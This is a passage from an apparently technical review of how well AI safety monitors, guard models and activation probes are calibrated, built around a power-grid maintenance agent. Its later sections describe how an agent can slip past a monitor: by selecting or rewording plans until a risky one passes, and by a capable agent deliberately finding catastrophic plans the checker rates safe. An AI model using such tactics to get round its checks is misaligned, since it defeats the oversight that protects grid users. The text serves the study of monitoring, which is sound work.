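Hu also computed the ECE separately for harmless and harmful texts. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE, all texts | ECE, harmless | ECE, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

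OLMo had the lowest overall ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed more than half of the harmful texts. A company that chose its monitor by ECE alone would pick the model most likely to miss harmful texts. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change which texts the model classifies as harmful. The figures are also based on the assumption that half of all texts are harmful, so the company would have to correct the scores for a much lower base rate.

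Guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, with an ECE of 0.13 compared with about 0.21 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful texts, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its rules cover only four types of harm. A guard model can be well calibrated for the harms in its rules and still label everything else safe, and none of these benchmarks was about firmware.

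*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which probably has the best calibration figure among recent guards, an average ECE of 0.09. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the text fits each label instead of predicting the label from the text. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying, but their confidence was less reliable. *Safety Reconstructed* also counts how often a guard is wrong with a confidence above 0.9, because people are unlikely to check those errors. Even that cut-off is far too loose for the company, since 90% confidence that a text is safe still leaves a 10% chance of harm, which is 100 times the company's threshold of 0.001.

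### Predicting an unsafe reply before it is written

A guard judges text that already exists. After a chatbot has written the first few tokens of a reply, *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the full reply will be unsafe.

To create the training targets, they had the chatbot continue each opening 16 times and used another model to judge every continuation. The target is the share judged unsafe:

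C = (1/N) · Σₙ J(Rₙ)

Here Rₙ is one of the N full replies, and J is 1 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0 if not. If 4 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the chatbot's output probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

The table compares several readings after ten tokens, for replies by Qwen3-8B to one set of prompts.

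| Reading | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3Guard, version for unfinished replies | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, so the last three readings do worse than that constant guess. Much of this comes from a mismatch between what the readings target and what the test measures. Llama-Guard3, for instance, was trained to classify finished text, while ProbGuard was trained on exactly the quantity in the test. Across three chatbots and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations and the best ECE in eight.

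Huang and colleagues also trained a version of ProbGuard on hidden states, with the same targets, and its ECE was 0.03 and its Brier score 0.09, so the linear probe's poor result doesn't show that hidden states lack the information. A version that saw only the tokens the chatbot had written did better still, with a Brier score of 0.02. The opening words of a reply evidently contain most of the information about how it will end. That may not be true of the maintenance agent's command, which can have the same wording whether the firmware is sound or faulty.

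ProbGuard comes closer than the guards to what the company needs, because its target is the frequency of a future event. But that event is a judge's verdict on a text. In a test against human-made benchmark labels, the judge classified 5.8% of the safe replies as unsafe. At that rate, an opening that always leads to a safe reply would have an average target of about 0.058, which is 58 times the company's threshold. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 classified between 39% and 49% of the same safe replies as unsafe. Their criteria may have been stricter. If so, a probability that is well calibrated under one definition of "unsafe" would be far too low under another.

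### Probes for high-stakes situations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages and various tones, and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. The researchers kept only examples rated 1 to 3 or 8 to 10.

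The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers' preferred design, an attention probe, learns two sets of weights. One set, v, gives each token a score for stakes, and the other, q, determines how much that token counts:

f = Σₛ aₛ (v·hₛ), where aₛ = exp(q·hₛ) / Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)

The S-shaped function then turns f into a number between 0 and 1. Probes that read only the last token consistently did worse, because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A company that probes only the end of the agent's plan could miss information in the same way.

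On six new datasets, which included medical records, conversations with tool use and posts about mental health, the attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.92. By the researchers' formulas, it needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. This comparison assumes that Llama is already running, so getting its hidden states takes no extra computation.

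When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They therefore recommend probes as a first filter, with a monitor that uses more compute for the doubtful cases.

They also plotted the probe's readings against the labels. The readings were mostly too low, especially for the posts about mental health, so they used the median reading instead of 0.5 as the point where the probe is most uncertain. The language-model monitors were poorly calibrated too. The plots can't show how the probe would rate moderate stakes, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test sets as well. Truth probes have a similar gap for uncertain claims.

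Single words could distort the probe's ratings. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its rating changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Understated wording, such as "minor wound", sometimes lowered the rating in serious situations. An engineer's ticket that calls the company's firmware update a "minor patch" would probably have a similar effect.

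### Probes for misuse of Gemini

Google has deployed similar probes in its public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate questions from security engineers.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short requests and conversations of several turns, then tested them on other kinds of input. The table shows the errors of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a monitor. The researchers selected the windowed probe for further experiments.

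| Test | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Missed: attacks within very long inputs | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed: attacks disguised by another model | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| Flagged: harmless very long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

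The averaging probe failed on long inputs because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack each score 5 and the 900,000 tokens around them each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. The windowed probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a short harmful passage still stands out. Relying even more on the highest scores causes false alarms. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the attacks in long inputs but flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

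To turn readings into decisions, Kramár and colleagues chose a cut-off that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, whereas the company would want missed blackouts to count far more. Such a cut-off requires only a good ranking, but it can fail if the scores shift. On long inputs, the attention probe missed most attacks and flagged none of the harmless texts, as would happen if all its scores had dropped. If they had, a lower cut-off might have caught some of the attacks it missed. The same drop would make a calibrated probability far too low. The maintenance agent works through long logs and configuration files, so the company would have to check for such a drop before trusting any probe.

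When the windowed probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of inputs, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimated error was lower than for either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A second monitor can correct many of a probe's mistakes, but here both were meant to detect requests for help with an attack, so neither would probably flag an honest engineer's request for a routine update.

### Three different targets

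These systems are often described as measuring "risk" or "harm", but their training labels answer different questions.

| Target | What a positive label means | How someone assigns the label |
|---|---|---|
| Policy label | The text breaks a set of content rules | Reads the text |
| Topic or stakes label | The text is about an attack, or about a situation where mistakes could be serious | Reads the text |
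| Consequence of an action | The action caused a wide blackout | Carries out or simulates the action and observes the grid |

Suppose the agent is about to send the command "Deploy release 4.2 to all controllers at midnight". It has read the code and found that the release makes every controller disconnect its line when it restarts. Its credence in a wide blackout is 0.9. The table compares this command with two harmless steps, using invented scores.

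| Agent's next step | Guard: "unsafe" | Stakes probe | Agent's credence in a wide blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy release 4.2 to all controllers at midnight | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Write a briefing on how attackers could black out the grid | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Test the emergency shut-off on a disconnected controller | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |

If the company blocks everything that scores above 0.5 on either reading, it stops the briefing and the test but lets the deployment through. A limit low enough to stop the deployment would block nearly everything. This can happen even when the scores are well calibrated. If 1% of texts with a guard score of 0.01 break the content rules, the guard is perfectly calibrated at that score, yet a text with that score can still carry a 90% chance of a blackout.

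The stakes probe might give a high reading to every command that involves the power grid. Those readings would be correct, since mistakes there can be serious, but they would be just as high for a sound update as for a faulty one. Similarly, a surgeon's routine question is high-stakes even if the operation almost never goes wrong.

In principle, a probe has an advantage over a guard here, because the guard sees only the text, while the agent's hidden states may also reflect its inferences about the code. Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes did better than language-model monitors at detecting attacks written in cipher, perhaps because the hidden states contained the decoded meaning. But McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on stakes labels that GPT-4o assigned from the text alone, so nothing in the training taught the probe to use inferences that are missing from the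 text. They leave open whether access to hidden states can reveal dangers that other monitors would miss, or only reduces the computation needed for monitoring.

### Directions for risk, probability and utility

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) searched for directions in the hidden states that correspond to more general concepts, such as risk, probability and utility (how good or bad an outcome is). Such a direction would address the company's question more directly than a list of forbidden topics.

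Risk would still be the wrong quantity if it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is, because the never-knowingly-catastrophic standard depends only on the probability of catastrophe. A 50% chance of cutting off 20 households and a 0.001% chance of cutting off a million both have an expected loss of 10 households, so a direction that tracked expected loss would give both the same reading. But only the second involves a possible catastrophe, and its probability is well below the company's threshold.

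A direction for probability would avoid this problem, but the company would need to know its scale and make sure it tracks the right event. The hidden states for a single command may reflect the probabilities that the installation succeeds, that the engineer approves it and that the grid stays up, and a general direction for "likely" could track any of these.

The company could adapt ProbGuard's method to get labels for the right event. It would save the agent's state just before a command, run the command many times in a simulator of the grid under different weather and demand, and use the share of runs that end in a wide blackout as the target. A probe trained on these targets would at least predict a consequence, but its accuracy would depend on the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the part of the controller that contains the fault in release 4.2, every simulated run ends safely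 and the target is zero, even though the agent's credence in a blackout is 0.9.

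## Is a probe's number the model's own credence?

A correctness probe gets its scale from the labels that researchers use to train it. The same is true of a probe that the electricity company trains on records of outages, which limits what good calibration can show:

1. A probe trained with log loss estimates how often the label is positive among cases with similar hidden states, P(y = 1 | h).
2. That frequency exists whatever the hidden states represent, even if the model has no view about the event.
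3. A probe can therefore be well calibrated when the model has no credence in the event.
4. So good calibration does not show that the probe's number is the model's credence.

The probe's number could still be the agent's own credence. If that credence is well calibrated and nothing else in the agent's hidden states would improve on it, a good probe will return it. But the company would see the same calibration scores whether or not the number was the agent's credence.

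### A probe that returns 5%

Suppose the agent has no view about whether its commands cause outages. When it finishes writing a command, its hidden state contains only one relevant feature, which records whether the command touches live equipment. The company trains a probe on 10,000 past commands:

| Commands | Number | Outages | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch live equipment | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
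| Do not touch live equipment | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 |

Because log loss is proper, the probe learns the outage rate of each group. On new commands of the same kind, the probe's ECE would be close to zero and its AUROC about 0.88. The 5% risk estimate exists only in the probe's weights, although the company might mistake it for the agent's own.

Suppose a second company runs an identical copy of the agent on newer equipment, where only 1% of such commands cause outages. Its probe returns 0.01 for the same hidden state, and both probes are calibrated. But identical agents reading the same command must have the same credence, if they have one, so at least one of the readings is not that credence.

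Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, that labels add outside information to a probe, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's belief.

### What would count against the argument

The company could test the argument by using the probe in a new setting without retraining it. Suppose the agent also maintains water pumps and has read that only 0.5% of commands to live pumps cause a failure. A probe that had only learned the outage rate for substations would still return 0.05. If it returned 0.005 instead, the substation records could not explain the reading, and the estimate would have to come from the agent.

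Existing results suggest that a probe's rankings transfer to new data better than its probability scale does. In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiments, the smallest model's probe classified 90% of conclusions correctly on unfamiliar forms of argument, with the cut-off left at 0.5. But valid conclusions made up half of both the training and test sets, so the probe never had to adjust to a new frequency. When Kadavath and colleagues moved their P(IK) head from trivia to arithmetic, it ranked questions very well but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. We would expect this if the ranking came from the hidden states and the scale from the labels.

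A ranking that transfers can still be misleading. Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal from keyword labels also transferred to new forms of argument.

A reading that needs no labels would be better evidence of the model's own credence. The margin between the "YES" and "NO" logits needs none, and it ranked the logical conclusions nearly as well as a probe did, although the smallest model's margin needed a new cut-off. So the labels can't have supplied all the information that probes find. Contrast-consistent search also needs no labels, but it may find a prominent feature other than truth.

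The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested may be the best counterexample, because their answers were calibrated without a probe or any correction. Those models must have learned a graded quantity from their own training, but a probe trained on outages may not read that quantity.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the agent has a credence, a probe trained on human labels may find something else. Christiano and colleagues call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a model, called the predictor, that predicts camera images. It has to take any tampering into account to predict them correctly.

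Researchers could add a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would have to train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. For example, they could let a weak AI run the building, so that any tampering would be obvious.

Two very different reporters would have the same training loss, because they give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. A direct translator finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and converts it into human terms. A human simulator uses the predicted video to infer what a person watching it would believe.

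The same problem arises if engineers label the effects of firmware updates from what they see in the control room:

| Update | What the agent expects | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repair | No blackout | No blackout | No blackout |
| Obvious fault | Blackout | Blackout | Blackout |
| Fault that also freezes the displays at normal voltage | Blackout | Blackout | No blackout |

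Engineers can label only the first two rows correctly. If they label the third row from the frozen displays, the simulator reproduces their mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator. Using outage records instead of engineers' judgements helps only if the recording equipment still works.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor already models the situation. They worry that nothing in the loss favours this, but they do not claim that training will produce the simulator.

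One suggested remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick a situation that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then change with the state without revealing the predictor's latent knowledge.

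A model trained on human writing may already represent what an engineer would conclude, and a linear probe could read that representation even though the probe is too simple to simulate an engineer itself. Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar when their probes learned Alice's opinion of a film review instead of the review's own sentiment.

### Do language models have credences to find?

We have assumed so far that it makes sense to attribute credences to a language model. Keeling and Street defend three claims about these attributions: one about what researchers mean by them, one about whether the credences exist, and one about whether current methods can measure them.

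Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean attributions of confidence literally. A statement that a model is 75% confident about who directed a film can't just be shorthand for a token probability, because the statement is about the film. Researchers also want more than useful numbers, since many say they want models to be honest about their internal states.

The metaphysical claim is that credences plausibly exist in language models, although the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street accept that hidden states contain information about truth, because probes can use them to predict truth better than chance, but they argue that this information might not be a belief. If a model had desires whose strength correlated with the truth, a probe could use those to predict it too. A representation of truth also might not come in degrees.

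Their epistemic claim is that current methods may fail to measure models' credences even if models have them. A single stated percentage is a random draw from several the model might have given. Repeated sampling helps, but the spread of answers depends on the temperature and other settings the user chooses. They suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, but see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.

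One way to get a credence from output probabilities is to find a rule that connects tokens to propositions. One candidate is the ratio used in P(True), with synonyms such as "sure" counted alongside "Yes". But this ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express degrees of belief. It isn't clear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a single credence.

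Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend the ratio that Keeling and Street reject:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Hofweber and colleagues argue that "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's confidence. The comment ought to match the credence, so it shouldn't help to define the credence. This argument works less well for "unsure", which contains no assent or dissent to count. They also accept that their definition fails for models that have learned to lie.

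They agree, however, that something can carry information without being a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife in this way, and so does the live-equipment feature about its subject. On their account, a base model's internal states are not beliefs because they need only help it predict text, but fine-tuning for truthfulness may turn them into beliefs. This is awkward for the company, because fine-tuning can also distort the output probabilities that the ratio depends on.

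A stronger reply to Keeling and Street comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat the credence as an unknown number z and each response as a noisy measurement of it, so no single output has to equal the credence. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they requested 16 different outputs, including percentages, ratings, decisions and bets.

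For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that the log-odds of acting depend on z in a straight line:

ln(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = α + β · ln(z / (1 − z))

If the action is refusing to push an update, and α = 6.6 and β = 3, the agent refuses half the time when z is about 0.1. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the answers to probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers for z instead of one did not detectably improve the results.

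This is good evidence that one graded quantity underlies many of a capable model's answers and choices. It also weakens the objection about wording, because no single phrasing has to be the right one. But Keeling and Street require a state that causes behaviour, and a number can predict behaviour without causing it. The scale of z also comes from the model's stated probabilities, so a consistent distortion in those would carry over to z. An agent that always answered and acted as if a dangerous update were safe would get a low z even if it expected harm.

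Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so the company would need a reading from the run that is about to push the update.

### Do the readings obey the rules of probability?

Credences should follow the rules of probability, at least roughly. The probabilities of a blackout and of no blackout should sum to 1, and the probability of a widespread blackout shouldn't exceed the probability that some blackout occurs. Probe readings that badly broke these rules would be hard to treat as credences.

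Probes can pass this test even when the model has no credence in the events. Suppose that 5% of commands to live equipment cause an outage and 1% cause a wide blackout. Two probes trained on these labels would return 0.05 and 0.01, even though the agent in the example has no view about either event. These numbers obey the rule because frequencies from a single set of records always obey the rules of probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also concludes that coherence is not enough, because many structures inside a model are likely to satisfy it. It adds the criteria of accuracy, use by the model, and uniformity, which means that the same representation works across subjects.

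The test is harder when one probe has to read many different statements, as in the study of belief stability by Dies and colleagues. In their logic, "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so its reading should never be higher than the reading for P. At most 0.21% of the pairs they tested met all such conditions exactly, although small adjustments would usually have made the rest comply. This approximate agreement may come partly from the labels, since they labelled the conditional statements by the same logic.

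The readings also depended on the method. A mass-mean probe departed further from the rules, and a second way of estimating conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but gave very different values. Dies and colleagues therefore regard the readings as estimates of how strongly the hidden states support a statement, not as direct observations of a unique credence.

### Do they respond properly to evidence?

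A credence should change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose the agent's credence in a wide blackout is 0.001, and it then reads that the firmware failed a laboratory test. Releases that would cause a blackout fail this test 90% of the time, and other releases fail it 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds should grow by a factor of 90:

(0.001/0.999) · (0.90/0.01) ≈ 0.090

This is a probability of about 0.083. The live-equipment probe would still return 0.05, because the command touches the same equipment. If the reading of a probe that had never trained on test reports rose from 0.001 to about 0.083, the rise would be hard to explain by labels alone.

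Adding or removing news articles changed the readings of Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe, but the experiment doesn't show whether the changes were the right size.

Dies and colleagues tested how well a model's beliefs withstand challenges. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less secure. To define a belief's stability, they consider the other statements that the model doesn't reject. Stability is the share of these that, when taken as given, leave support for the belief above a threshold. They calculated stability from probe readings, then paired beliefs that had similar readings but different stability.

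For each belief, the researchers asked the model whether the statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and recorded the average change in the output probability of the original answer. The probability changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The median difference for each of the three topics was small (0.011 to 0.026), and the uncertainty range was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations.

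The readings therefore contain some information about a model's later behavior, beyond how strongly it supports a single statement. But the challenges imitated a user who disagrees, and disagreement alone is weak evidence about a fact such as where Oslo is, so a model that changed its answer might have been giving in to pressure instead of updating properly.

### Do they guide the agent's choices?

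Credences should also affect what an agent does. Yamin and colleagues propose two tests that need only a model's outputs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a medical decision about the same patient.

If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the disease, also knowing its decision shouldn't help anyone predict whether the patient has it. For the maintenance agent, the company could look at all updates for which the agent gives a 2% chance of an outage. If the updates it declines to push cause outages more often than those it pushes, the agent has information that the 2% doesn't reflect. In tests across four medical settings, the models' decisions did add information beyond the stated probabilities, but only a little for the strongest models.

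This test is useful for stated probabilities, but it can't settle whether a probe's number is the agent's own credence. Suppose a perfect probe returns r = P(y = 1 | h), and the agent's decision depends only on h and chance. Among cases with the same r, the outage rate is r whatever else h contains, so the decision gives no further information about outages. A perfect label-trained probe would therefore always pass the test, even if the agent had no credence.

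The other test checks whether choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. Related work has found such patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts fairly consistently based on whether their stated chance of success was above a threshold. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that simple models fitted to a language model's past choices predict its new choices well. But an agent trained to be careful around live equipment could also pass this test, because it would refuse more often as the live-equipment probe's reading rose.

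To find out whether the agent uses the number, researchers have to change it. They could move the hidden state along the probe's direction until the reading rises from 0.0005 to 0.05, then see whether the agent stops pushing the update. Marks and Tegmark's experiments with truth directions show that such interventions can change whether a model labels a statement as true. However, strengthening the live-equipment feature might also stop a careful agent, so stopping alone would not show that the number is the agent's credence.

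The researchers would therefore need to check that the agent's other beliefs about the command stay the same. They could also adapt Smolin and Wilder's method to look at many choices that depend on a blackout, such as whether to warn hospitals or start backup generators. If the reading is the agent's credence, all of these choices should shift as it changes, each at its own threshold. Even a probe that passes these tests may become unreliable if the model is later trained against it.

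### Words that a model is ready to say

Recent work on Anthropic's Claude models offers a way to read and change hidden states without training on labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's present and later outputs, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix J converts a hidden state h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

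scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W holds the model's own output weights, and norm rescales the vector. A word scores high if the hidden state tends to make the model say it at some point, even if the model isn't about to say it. No outcome labels go into J, so the argument about calibration doesn't apply to it.

The lens also finds concepts that the model uses in its reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" before answering "8". When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with a middle step that the question leaves unstated, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another example, swapping representations related to "repeat" and "switch" reversed the model's choice between two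 options.

This comes closer to the causal test than most probe experiments do, but the scores are not credences. The softmax normalizes scores across words, so the score for "blackout" could fall because "voltage" became more prominent, even if the risk stayed the same. The researchers also measured "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between a hidden state and a word's direction. This is a graded measure of how strongly a concept is present, and it predicts how well an exchange will work. But an agent working carefully to prevent a blackout might represent the concept strongly while giving a blackout almost no chance of happening. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, it appeared more often than when they gave no instruction.

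A low score would not rule out a high credence either. The lens mainly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and some computations don't depend on the representations it finds. When the representation of "Spanish" was replaced with that of "French", the model answered questions about a Spanish passage's language as if the passage were French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into it. The agent might likewise assess an update's risk without using the representation of "blackout" that the lens finds.

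The lens could still help researchers look for a graded credence. They could replace "unlikely" with "likely" while the agent considers an update, vary the strength of the change in small steps, and record the agent's stated probability and its decision. If the two moved together, and only for questions about a blackout, the researchers would have found something that behaves like a credence, though they would still need to work out which strength corresponds to 0.001.

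## Can a reading be checked for events that are rare or have never happened?

To check a reading of 0.001, the electricity company would normally collect many updates with that reading and count how many caused a wide blackout. If the reading is calibrated, about one in 1,000 should have done so. But the company may never have had a wide blackout, and errors in probabilities this small barely change the usual measures of calibration.

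### Why a tenfold error looks tiny

Suppose a monitor returns 0.0001 for every update when the true rate of wide blackouts is 0.001. It understates the risk tenfold, so over 10,000 updates the company would expect one blackout and get about ten. But all its predictions fall into one bin, so its ECE is only 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, about an eighth of the ECE that OpenAI reported for GPT-4's base model.

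Squared error, which the Brier score uses, is also lopsided in the wrong direction. It penalises a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the Itakura–Saito loss instead, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

D = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

| True probability | Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
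|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000008 | 6.7 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000000001 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.7 |

This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often is for rare events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add a small constant to keep the loss finite. With a constant of 0.00001, an estimate of zero for a true probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 95. Their version also lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

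These scores compare an estimate with the true probability, so they can be computed only when that probability is known. Wu and Hilton could measure the true probability because they studied small language models and ran them on more than four billion random inputs. But the company sees only whether each update caused a blackout, not how likely the blackout was.

### How much does a clean record prove?

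If the blackout rate is p, the chance of seeing no blackout in n independent updates is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n updates without a blackout. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 updates without a blackout, which would take 58 years at ten updates a week. One blackout in those 30,000 updates would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

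The updates also have to be independent of each other and comparable to the ones the company is deciding on. If only 30 of the 30,000 had readings near the company's threshold of 0.001, the clean record can only bound the rate in that group below about 0.1. Sending one release to 500 substations is closer to one trial than to 500, because the same fault would affect them all. A record from last year's agent and controllers may not apply to this year's.

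A clean record can accumulate without harm, but the company would probably have to cause several widespread blackouts to learn from outcomes that a reading of 0.0001 should have been 0.001.

### Correcting for the base rate

Researchers usually get around the shortage of harmful cases by collecting them deliberately. Many of the tests of harm probes and guard models used data in which about half the cases were harmful. A reading calibrated on such data is far too high for ordinary use, but Bayes' rule gives a correction. If harmful cases make up a share s of the calibration data and a share π of real cases, then

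real odds = reading's odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)]

A probe calibrated on data in which half the cases are harmful will overstate the risk if harm occurs in only 1 of 10,000 real cases. Correcting for the difference in base rates divides the probe's odds by 9,999, so a reading of 0.9 becomes about 0.0009. The same correction applies to truth probes.

On the probe's original scale, the company's threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a reading of about 0.91, so the readings for all higher probabilities fall between 0.91 and 1. A reading of 0.99 corresponds to a blackout probability of 0.0098, and a reading of 0.999 to 0.091. An error of 0.009 near the top of the scale can therefore make the estimated probability of a blackout wrong by a factor of nine.

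The result also depends on a base rate that the company doesn't know. If wide blackouts follow 1 in 1,000 updates instead of 1 in 10,000, the reading of 0.9 becomes 0.0089 and the company should block the update. The company would need around 3,000 updates without a wide blackout to rule out the higher rate.

The formula assumes that harmful cases produce each reading as often in practice as in the calibration data, and that harmless cases do too. Suppose the engineers built their harmful examples by planting obvious faults. Real faults are subtler and would often get low readings, which the correction would then divide by 9,999. As with truth probes, the correction could also count the rarity of blackouts twice if the agent has already taken it into account.

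### Where the threshold comes from

Let B be the benefit of an update and L the loss from a wide blackout. Acting is worthwhile on average if B is greater than p·L, so the company should block the update when

p > B/L

If the update is worth €20,000 and a wide blackout costs €20 million, the threshold is 0.001. If the blackout costs €2 billion, the threshold is 0.00001. Given the bound of 3/n, the company needs about 3L/B uneventful trials to show that the average update is safe enough. This number grows in proportion to the damage, from 3,000 in the first case to 300,000 in the second.

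The formula works for losses that the company could accept in exchange for a large enough benefit. No finite L can represent a blackout that must never happen, so the company would have to limit the total risk over the agent's lifetime and divide that limit among the actions it expects the agent to take.

### Searching for a plan that passes

Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans for installing an update. For 900 of them the chance of a widespread blackout is 0.0001, and for the other 100 it is 0.05. The monitor passes all the safe plans and catches 99 of the risky ones. If the agent picks at random from the 901 plans that pass, the average risk is about 0.00016, well below the threshold.

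Now suppose the risky plans finish sooner because they skip the gradual rollout, and the agent's training has rewarded speed. The agent will choose the one risky plan that passed, and the risk is 0.05. The monitor is as accurate as before, but the agent's search has selected the plan that the monitor wrongly passed. This can happen even if the agent isn't optimizing for a blackout and has no information about how the monitor works. If the agent can reword a blocked plan and submit it again, and each new version has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 versions will pass.

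A capable agent could also deliberately search for harmful plans that will be rated as safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* points out that a model smarter than the system that checks it could work out which catastrophic outputs the checker will rate as safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists among its open problems that an agent may learn to find loopholes in a risk estimator. The company could hide the readings from the agent and limit resubmissions. But the error rate it measures on past plans, which nobody had optimised to pass, may be much lower than the error rate on the plans the agent submits.

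### Estimating rare behaviour from the network itself

The Alignment Research Center tries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without waiting for one, or even finding an input that would cause one. Let x be a situation drawn from a distribution D, M(x) the action the model takes, and C a catastrophe detector that returns 1 if the action would be catastrophic. The goal is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D

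This is a frequency across many situations, not the agent's credence in any one of them, but anyone checking very small readings has the same shortage of cases.

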